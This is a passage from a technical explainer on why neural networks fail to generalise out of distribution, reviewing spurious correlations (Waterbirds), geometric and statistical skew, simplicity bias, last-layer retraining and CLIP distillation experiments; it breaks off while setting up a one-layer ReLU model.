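# Why neural networks fail to generalise out of distribution, and why no single explanation covers all cases

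## What out-of-distribution generalisation is and why training data do not settle it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to give correct outputs on inputs that differ systematically from the examples it learned from. Neural networks, the systems behind current image classifiers and language models, often lack it. A network can score almost perfectly on fresh data of the kind it trained on but fail on data that differ in ways a person might hardly notice. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and whether any single one covers all the known cases is an open question.

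### Training, distributions and shift

A neural network computes a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training needs examples, each an input x with its correct answer or label y, and a loss ℓ, which measures how far an output lies from the label. Over n examples the average loss is

L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)].

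Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) points in the direction in which L rises fastest and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. L depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

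Statisticians treat the examples as random draws from a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD data sometimes include inputs that could never occur in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, define generalisation formally for a learner that trains on m examples from a distribution μ₁ and is tested on a distribution μ₂. The learner generalises to within ε if its expected test loss is at most ε. Setting μ₁ = μ₂ gives the ordinary ID case.

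Any difference between the training and test distributions counts as a shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is given night-time ones. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but each class looks the same, as when an outbreak makes a rare disease common without altering its symptoms. Under concept shift, the relationship between input and label changes. For example, a bank may broaden its definition of a risky loan, so that an applicant it once labelled safe is now labelled risky.

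Networks fail under concept shift because the rule they learned is no longer correct. Failure under covariate shift is harder to explain, since the correct answer for each input stays the same. A network that had learned the right rule for all inputs would still be right, so one that fails must have learned a different rule that happened to match the right one on the training data.

### The red pixel

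Learning theory has strong guarantees for in-distribution (ID) data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates the classic one, which Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989. Suppose the correct rule belongs to a class of candidate rules with VC dimension d, meaning that d is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Then, given (d/ε) · log(1/(δε)) random examples, up to a constant factor, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in the class that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. The proof relies on the fact that a rule that is often wrong would probably have been wrong on at least one of the examples. This reasoning fails when the errors can be on inputs that the training distribution never produces.

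Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for different training and test distributions, provided that anything common in the test had at least some probability in training. The required number of examples grows as this overlap shrinks, and the guarantee no longer holds when the overlap reaches zero.

Their example is a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, in a training set where the top-left pixel is always red. Let a be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let p be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule is to output a. Another rule is "a XOR p", which gives 1 when exactly one of a and p is 1. In training p is always 0, so the two rules give the same output on every photograph. When the pixel is yellow, "a XOR p" labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. The two rules are also almost equally easy to represent in a neural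 network.

Hardly anyone expects a real classifier to break like this, yet classical theory cannot explain why it would succeed. Domain adaptation theory does cover differing distributions, but its bounds add a penalty for how well the candidate rules can tell training inputs from test inputs. Here the colour of one pixel separates them perfectly, so the penalty reaches its maximum and the bound becomes vacuous. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that an explanation must appeal to which rules the learning algorithm favours by default, and they prove that favouring rules that use few input features can be enough under certain conditions.

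The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this puzzle for ordinary reasoning in 1946 with his invented word "grue". In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, grue means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally. Goodman argued that which description is simpler depends on the vocabulary. Grue seems needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until the date, then green) would need the date to define "green". Likewise, one could set up a learner for which "a XOR p" is the elementary rule and "a" is the contrived one.

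### Sixteen rules that all fit

Rules that fit the training data perfectly can still differ on unseen inputs. If a task has three binary variables, a, b and p, there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. If p is always 0 in training, the training data cover the 4 inputs with p = 0 and none of the others. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 8 inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Perfect training performance fixes the outputs for the 4 seen inputs but not for the other 4, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit perfectly. For any unseen input, 8 of these rules assign 0 and 8 assign 1.

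Suppose the right answer is always a. Four of the sixteen rules then behave as follows.

| Rule | Correct on the 4 seen inputs (p = 0) | Answers on the unseen inputs (p = 1; ab = 00, 01, 10, 11) | Correct on the unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| a AND NOT p | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| a OR p | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| a XOR p | 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

Of the sixteen rules, one gets all four unseen inputs right, four get three right, six get two, four get one, and one gets none. The average is two out of four, the same as guessing. Even a million more examples with p = 0 would not eliminate any of these rules.

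*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general formula for the number of functions that fit the training data. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the training data cover m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. At each unseen input, the same number of these functions give each of the k answers.

The same arithmetic applies to ID tests, which also contain inputs that were absent from training. Yet trained networks do well on ID tests, so the functions they learn cannot be an even sample of the functions that fit the training data. Something other than the data must therefore select the function, but the count does not identify it.

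### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer developed counts of this sort into the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the standard version for two labels, in which every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs outside its training set, averaged uniformly over all possible learning situations. A method that picks whichever rule did worst on held-out examples therefore has the same expected error as one that picks whichever did best.

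Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this result depends on the uniform average, which makes each unseen label a coin toss unrelated to the seen ones. Using that average amounts to assuming in advance that learning is impossible, so they reject the conclusion some readers have drawn, that all learning algorithms are equally good. They accept the more modest result that no procedure that takes in only data can succeed universally, and that every such procedure must have an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a learning algorithm's performance is an inner product of two vectors indexed by all possible target functions. Roughly, an algorithm does well to the extent that its bias matches the functions that actually occur.

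Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a bias's success on earlier tasks does not solve the problem either, because predicting the next task from earlier tasks is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies.

So the theorems rule out learning without assumptions, but they still allow a theory of the assumptions built into a particular kind of network. Researchers can measure a network's bias, and in simple cases derive it. Whether anyone can justify a bias from first principles is a question for philosophers of induction.

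### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one function over another when both fit the training data. In a neural network, it comes partly from the architecture, the fixed structure of layers, connections, activation functions (which transform each unit's output) and any encoding of position. It also comes from the optimiser (the update rule, with its learning rate), the initialisation (the random starting weights) and the order of the training examples. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds regularisation, the way text is cut into tokens, and the set-up at the time of use.

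Experiments with a frozen input, a formal version of the red pixel example, show such a bias. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on strings of 15 bits, each +1 or −1. In one task the networks had to output the product of two of the bits, x₀x₁, and training left out every string in which both were −1. On the remaining strings the product equals x₀ + x₁ − 1, but on the missing ones the product is +1 and x₀ + x₁ − 1 is −3. A Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, on average over ten runs. That expression has degree 1, since no term multiplies two bits together, while the product has degree 2. Across the tasks in this set, the networks came close to the lowest-degree function that fit the training data.

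The reason for the bias towards low-degree functions is known for random-features models, in which only the output weights train and the earlier weights keep their random starting values. With d input bits and a suitable activation function, terms of degree k appear in the random features with a strength of about d^(−k/2). A function with high-degree terms therefore needs large output weights, whereas gradient descent starting from zero finds the function that fits the training data with the smallest output weights. If the activation function is the square, z², terms of degree 1 lose their priority over terms of degree 2. The bias also weakened in some other architectures and at very large learning rates.

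A preference for low-degree functions is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit data with functions that are simple under some stated measure. The measure must be stated because any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in a suitably chosen description language, which is Goodman's point again, made here by Ebtekar and colleagues. They cite evidence that networks favour functions that are simple in computational terms, but different measures can select different functions.

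*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four input bits. If x₁ is +1, the answer is x₂x₃, and if x₁ is −1, the answer is x₃x₄. In training, x₂ is always +1. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data gives x₃ when x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ otherwise, so it is wrong on half of the inputs where x₂ is −1. In the experiments, networks followed the low-degree prediction quite closely. Yet the true rule may well have the shorter description, because it always multiplies two neighbouring bits and uses x₁ to choose which two, so a learner biased towards short descriptions could have got this right.

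The same low-degree bias would lead the cat classifier to the correct rule, which does not involve the frozen pixel. However, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) showed in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that when inputs take more than two values and enter the network as plain integers, random-features models and Transformers may not learn the lowest-degree function.

### Five explanations to test

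UK AISI criticises most current explanations of OOD failure in language models for being made after the failure, without a theory that could have predicted it. The remedy is to ask what else would have to be true if each explanation were correct. Five explanations recur.

1. The data contain a misleading correlation. A spurious feature goes with the right answer in training but not in deployment, and the network relies on it in place of a core feature, one that determines the right answer in both. Breaking the correlation in the training data should then cure the failure.
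2. Training favours simple functions, and the right function is not the simplest that fits. This has content only if the measure of simplicity is independent of the failure it has to explain.
3. The data lack coverage: they include few or no inputs of the kind on which the network fails. Adding such inputs should help, and adding more of the old kind should not.
4. The architecture cannot express the needed rule, or gradient descent seldom reaches the weights that would express it. A different architecture should then succeed on the same data.
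5. The data leave the rule open and chance decides. Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, should then agree on ID tests and disagree on OOD ones.

More than one of these can hold at once. The red pixel example involves no misleading correlation, because a pixel that never changes colour cannot correlate with anything. It does involve missing coverage, but nearly every OOD failure does, almost by definition, so coverage alone explains rather little. It explains why the network can go wrong on photographs with a yellow pixel, but not which of the rules that fit the training data the network will follow there.

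## Image classifiers that rely on the background

A network trained to tell cows from camels will probably see most cows on grass and most camels on sand. It may then do very well on new, similar photographs but badly on cows in deserts and camels in meadows. Here the animal's shape is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. The same failure can have higher stakes. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) recounts that networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital.

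### The Waterbirds dataset

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with controlled backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted each one onto a picture of water or land, and labelled it "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background.

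| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land. Average accuracy weights the four groups by their share of the training data, so it measures ID performance. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier gets wrong most often, so it amounts to an OOD test on that group alone.

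Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They also trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
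| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These networks were at least 99.9% accurate on every group in the training data. A classifier that used only the background would get 240 of the Waterbirds training images wrong, so the Waterbirds network cannot have learned that rule. It learned a rule that generally relies on the background and also classifies those 240 exceptions correctly, but often fails on new exceptions.

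### Why the core feature is not enough

The bird alone determines the label of every image, so a network could ignore the background and still fit the training data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* why networks use the background anyway. Two explanations already existed. The background adds information if the core feature (here, the bird) is noisy, so a classifier that maximises accuracy should use it. Gradient descent may also make a network rely on a background that is simpler than the core feature.

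To show that neither condition is necessary, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of easy tasks. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, and a linear boundary is enough to use it. The spurious feature takes only two values and matches the label most of the time but not always. Among examples with the same label, the two features are independent. The classifier is linear:

h(x) = w_core · x_core + w_sp · x_sp + b.

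The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier outputs the sign of h(x). The background x_sp is also +1 or −1 and equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2.

In the simplest task of this kind, x_core is a single number equal to y. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin, y · h(x), of at least 1. A negative margin is an error. By symmetry, b is zero. Examples with a matching background require w_core + w_sp ≥ 1, and those with the wrong background require w_core − w_sp ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w_core ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0. This classifier ignores the background, however strong the correlation, as long as the training data contain exceptions for both labels. Real classifiers do rely on the background, so the example must leave something out.

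### Geometric skew

This account leaves out that some images are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to growing samples of handwritten digits and found that the norm of the weights, ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares), grew with the sample size. They observed this growth but did not derive it, and they guess that it happens because larger samples contain more rare and awkward examples.

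The minority is the set of training examples with the wrong background. Let w_all be the smallest core weights that give every training example a margin of 1, and let w_min be the smallest that give every minority example a margin of 1. Since the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖.

A classifier can fit the data using the core feature alone, with a squared norm of ‖w_all‖². It can also set w_sp = 1, so that the background gives each majority example its full margin of 1 and the core weights only need to avoid pushing the example to the wrong side. The background then contributes −1 to the margin of each minority example, so the core weights must contribute 2, which they do if they are set to 2w_min. If these weights put no majority example on the wrong side, the total squared norm is 1 + 4‖w_min‖². For example, if ‖w_all‖ = 10 and ‖w_min‖ = 2, the squared norm is 100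 with the core feature alone and 17 with the combination, so the max-margin classifier has to use the background.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. With r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖,

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

As the exceptions disappear from the training data, r falls towards 0 and w_sp rises to about 1. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by 2, so a margin of 1 becomes −1. As the correlation disappears, r rises towards 1 and the upper bound forces w_sp towards 0.

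They tested this on digits, with 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, and added a two-valued "background" that always matched the wrong class in the test data. The max-margin classifier's OOD accuracy fell steadily as they raised the correlation between background and class in the training data from none to perfect. The result isolates the geometric effect because it concerns the max-margin solution itself, not the path training takes towards it.

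The evidence for neural networks is less direct. Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, so that the colour matched the class in half of the training images. A ResNet lost about ten percentage points of accuracy or more when they broke the match. They attribute the loss to geometric skew because a network's weights also had to move further from their starting values to fit more images. In one series of runs, however, that distance levelled off, which they attribute to the learning rate decreasing during training.

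A classifier can rely on a spurious feature that a person would not notice. Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs tinted independently of the label, with all but about 20 of the 18,000 training images bluish. On greenish test images, accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points or more. Adding the blue and green channels gives the same picture under either tint, but subtracting green from blue gives a positive copy of the picture in bluish images and a negative copy in greenish ones. A classifier that uses this difference classifies bluish images correctly but makes errors on greenish ones. Accuracy fell less when one training image in ten was greenish.

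### Statistical skew

Gradient descent on the usual losses reaches the max-margin classifier only in the limit of endless training. Nagarajan and colleagues worked out what happens before then in the simple task above, where the max-margin classifier ignores the background. They used the exponential loss e^(−y·h(x)), which for a share p of matching examples is

L = p · e^(−(w_core + w_sp)) + (1 − p) · e^(−(w_core − w_sp)).

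Write u for w_core + w_sp and v for w_core − w_sp. With very small steps, gradient descent gives du/dt = 2p · e^(−u) and dv/dt = 2(1 − p) · e^(−v). Starting from zero, the solutions are

u = ln(1 + 2pt) and v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t),

so w_core = (u + v)/2 and w_sp = (u − v)/2. For p = 0.95, the share in Waterbirds, the weights develop as follows.

| Training time t | w_core | w_sp | w_sp / w_core |
|---|---|---|---|
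| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

At the start, every example has the same loss, so the weights move in the direction of the average example. w_sp grows at a rate of 2p − 1 = 0.9, and w_core at a rate of 1. Later, w_sp levels off at ½ · ln(p/(1 − p)), and its relative influence fades only as w_core outgrows it. This happens extremely slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the examples' margins increase, so w_core grows only with the logarithm of the training time. If p = 0.5, w_sp stays at zero.

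In this toy task, the leftover weight on the background feature causes no errors as long as both features keep their training values, because w_core is always larger. But at t = 1,000, a background feature a little over four times as strong as in training would reverse the answer.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with the opposite feature. They then duplicated images from the matching half until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points for a boundary to separate, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged and can affect the result only through how training proceeds. Networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, and the same happened with a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10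 network was not completely robust even without the duplicates, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that there are other causes.

"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" concludes that no unique mechanism explains this failure, even in the simplest tasks. However, while geometric and statistical skew produce a bad classifier in different ways, both start from the same correlation, and in the linear tasks the failure disappears when both skews are absent.

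### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) studies data in which simple and complex features all predict the label perfectly. It measures a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. This definition does not refer to how networks fail, so it meets the demand for an independent measure of simplicity.

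Shah and colleagues trained networks on several synthetic datasets. In one, a single linear boundary separates the classes using one feature, while several other features need boundaries with five linear pieces each. After training, they measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It fell to 0.5, which is chance, when they randomised the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all the complex ones. The networks had used only the simplest feature, and adding more complex ones did not help.

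How far this applies to natural images is less clear, because features have no general definition. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the early demonstrations used partly artificial datasets for this reason. Simplicity bias may also do harm without a shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), it can widen the accuracy gap between groups in balanced data merely because one group is more complex for the model.

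Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for this kind of neglect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and showed in a simplified model that frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Under the logistic loss, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.007 at m = 5. Once a quickly learned feature has given an example a large margin, the example contributes almost nothing towards learning any other feature.

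*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrated the effect with a two-layer network and points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points made the classes separable by a straight line, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several forms of regularisation, another optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

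Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks exclude this situation, since their core feature needs only a linear boundary and their spurious feature does not fit every example. One could still call geometric skew a simplicity bias, measured by the norm of the weights. Statistical skew is hard to describe that way, because in that case the classifier with the smallest norm is the one that ignores the background.

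A network may never learn the core feature if that feature receives too little gradient, whereas under the two skews it learns the feature but gives the background too much weight.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found a way to tell these possibilities apart. The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract. The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way, then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. If the network had never learned to recognise the birds, retraining the last layer should have helped little.

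| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

(The starting figures differ somewhat from those of Sagawa and colleagues because the training set-ups differ.)

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where every bird was on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without retraining the network. So the network could recognise the birds well enough, but the background overrode that information.

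These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have had features for recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images in two halves, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the spurious feature and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the top half predicted every training label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. But if the lower half showed another digit or an item of clothing, a new last layer could still recover the core feature from the network with high accuracy. When the lower half showed a photograph of a car or a truck, a combination Shah and colleagues had also used, the core feature was much more complex, and much of it could not be recovered if the correlation was perfect, though it could be at a correlation of 99%.

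This limits the cases that extreme simplicity bias can explain but does not refute it. Networks may fail to learn a core feature that is far more complex than a perfectly reliable shortcut, but in the common benchmarks they learn the core feature and underuse it.

Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar but weaker results with larger-scale pretrained models. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reduced its reliance on backgrounds. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Some of the texture bias therefore comes from earlier layers.

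### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent the failure during training. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Someone must specify the groups in advance, and the method by itself helped little on CelebA and MultiNLI. A network that fits every training example already has almost no loss in any group, leaving little to reduce.

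Group DRO worked when a strong penalty on large weights also kept the network from fitting every training example. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 84.6%, and 91.4% after further tuning. Under the same penalty, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell to 21.3%. Ordinary training minimises average error, so a network that can't fit every example makes its errors on the exceptions. Even on the training data, its accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7%.

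Since a new last layer does about as well as group DRO on Waterbirds, relearning the features seems to add little there.

### Infrared images of tissue

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks trained to detect tumours in prostate tissue. The researchers imaged the same tissue sections twice, once in ten infrared bands, which carry chemical information, and once in ordinary colour after staining. Average test accuracy was 83.9% for the stained images (95% interval about ±4 points) and 76.4% for the infrared ones (about ±5 points).

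The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When Oh and colleagues used another network to turn them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on these reached 83.2%. The classifiers trained directly on infrared images had learned to rely on the overall spectrum and made little use of spatial structure. Averaging out all spatial detail and retraining lowered the infrared classifiers' scores by less than half a point, but lowered the scores of classifiers for stained images by more than 20 points.

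Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. The spectrum is available directly in the pixels and predicts most of the training labels, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn shapes and textures. To support this explanation, they trained a network on each infrared band separately and found that the more useful a band's signal was without spatial context, the less the network responded to fine detail.

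Established robustness methods, such as reweighting hard examples, penalising features that vary between environments, suppressing simple features and changing the architecture, added only 0.1 to 4.0 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that most of these methods assume the easy feature is spurious, whereas the infrared spectrum does indicate cancer, so suppressing it also removes useful signal. Their comparison did not include last-layer retraining, so it is unclear whether the networks learned the spatial features but underused them. The labels are also a possible confound, because they came from the stained images and may favour classifiers trained on those images.

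### Which explanations fit

A misleading correlation between object and background best explains why these classifiers fail, because accuracy improves when the correlation is removed. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on water and land, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, against 73.8% with the usual correlation. The correlation alone does not explain why a network uses a feature it does not need, which requires the skews or something like them to explain.

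Missing coverage explains this failure less well than the small number of waterbirds on land (56 training images) suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Idrissi and colleagues, who randomly discarded training images until all groups were the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 images (4 groups of 56), yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%. Discarding images removes the correlation between bird type and background but cannot improve coverage.

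The same ResNet-50 does well on Waterbirds with balanced data or a new last layer, so the architecture is not the obstacle. Chance also matters little. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, ordinary training has a spread across runs of 2.4 points in worst-group accuracy and 0.1 points in average accuracy, while the gap between the two measures is 23 points.

Simplicity bias explains part of the failure. This explanation fits best where the spurious feature is much simpler than the core one and almost perfectly reliable, but Nagarajan and colleagues produced the failure without any such difference. Simplicity bias may also be the main cause in the infrared images, where the easy feature is a real sign of disease and breaking a correlation would not obviously fix the problem.

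## Failure without any misleading correlation

In Nagarajan and colleagues' simple linear task, a background that matches the label only half the time gets no weight, so changing it does no harm. This does not carry over to networks with non-linear activation functions. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved that one type of network also learns background features that carry no information about the label. Its outputs then get worse when those features shift. Before looking for a mechanism, the researchers tested whether networks fail OOD merely because they haven't been given good enough features to learn.

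### Copying a teacher that generalises

Most of the teachers were versions of CLIP, an image network that OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned web images and that does unusually well on OOD tests. For each teacher, Zhang and colleagues took a student network with the same architecture and random starting weights. They trained it only to match the teacher's representation of each training image as closely as possible, a procedure known as distillation. A representation is the list of numbers from which a network's last layer computes the class. They then froze both networks and trained a new linear last layer on each, using only ID data.

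In the main experiments, the students trained on ImageNet. The OOD score is an average over five test sets: newly collected photographs, objects in unusual settings, sketches, other renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. Other experiments used three more datasets. iWildCam contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras, and its test images come from new camera locations. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, and its test images come from a new hospital. For DomainNet, the students trained on photographs, paintings and clip art, and were tested on sketches.

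| Data | Network | Teacher, ID | Student, ID | Teacher, OOD | Student, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| Camelyon17 | ViT-B/16 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
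| iWildCam | ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |
| DomainNet | ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

(The scores are percentages correct, except for iWildCam, where they are F1 scores averaged over the species. The iWildCam teacher was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.)

The four ImageNet ResNets give the clearest comparison. Their students score within 0.6 points of the teachers on in-distribution (ID) images but about 8 to 12 points lower on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The Camelyon17 student also matches its teacher ID but scores 3 points lower OOD. Zhang and colleagues say the students generally match their teachers ID, but the other three students do not, so part of their OOD deficit may come from being worse networks overall.

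Copying did help. The students did better OOD than ordinary ImageNet networks with the same ID accuracy, and closed about half the gap between those networks and the teachers.

### Other possible reasons for the gap

Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the gap, because any correlation built into the teacher's representation should harm both teacher and student. This argument covers only the correlations that a student inherits, and a student could also learn new ones. For example, if the teacher recognises a cow by its shape, a student could produce nearly the same outputs on ImageNet by relying partly on grass, and would then fail when the cow is on a beach.

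Another possibility is that CLIP had already trained on images like those in the OOD tests. Zhang and colleagues reject this, citing *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), which found that CLIP lost little accuracy when trained without the images most similar to the test sets. However, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that the pruned data still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained one CLIP model on 57 million images that were almost all natural photographs, and another on an equally large random sample of web images. The two models had similar accuracy on photographs (39.7% and 37.0%), but on renditions the first scored 17.8% and the second 39.6%.

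Much of CLIP's advantage on sketches and renditions therefore probably comes from having trained on such images. This explanation is less convincing for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs. On ImageNet-A, the four ResNet students trail their teachers by 9 to 18 points, nearly as much as on the set of mixed renditions (13 to 19 points). Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP kept its robustness to shifted photographs when trained on photographs alone. But web photographs may cover many conditions that ImageNet lacks, so missing coverage remains a possible explanation for photographs too.

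The students may also have copied their teachers badly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often fail to match a teacher even on the data used for distillation, despite having enough capacity, and that a student can be accurate without copying its teacher faithfully. Better copying does seem to help. *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* (2023) reports substantially better OOD results when students imitate the teacher's representation space more closely. The gains can be small, however. *CLIP-RD* (2026) improved on an earlier distillation method by 1.1 to 2.0 points on shifted versions of ImageNet.

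The experiment shows that a good target representation is not enough for a student to generalise out of distribution when it trains on a narrower set of images than its teacher did. It does not show why, so the argument for feature contamination rests mainly on the theory.

### How a neuron picks up an irrelevant feature

Zhang and colleagues build each input x from many features, each of which is a direction m_j of length 1 at right angles to all the others:

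x = y · (sum of z_j · m_j over core features) + (sum of z_j · m_j over background features).

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each strength z_j is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the label and of the other strengths. A core feature therefore has the same sign as the label, while a background feature is positive for both classes, like a daylight tint in photographs of cats and dogs. In the OOD data, the core features behave as before, but the strengths of the background features lie between −1 and 0.

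The network has one layer of m neurons:

h(x) = a₁ · ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + a_m · ReLU(w_m · x).

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A neuron is active, or fires, when w · x is positive. The output weights a₁ to a_m each stay fixed at +1/m or −1/m, and training changes only the weights w₁ to w_m. The loss is max(0, 1 − y · h(x)), which is zero once the margin y · h(x) reaches 1.

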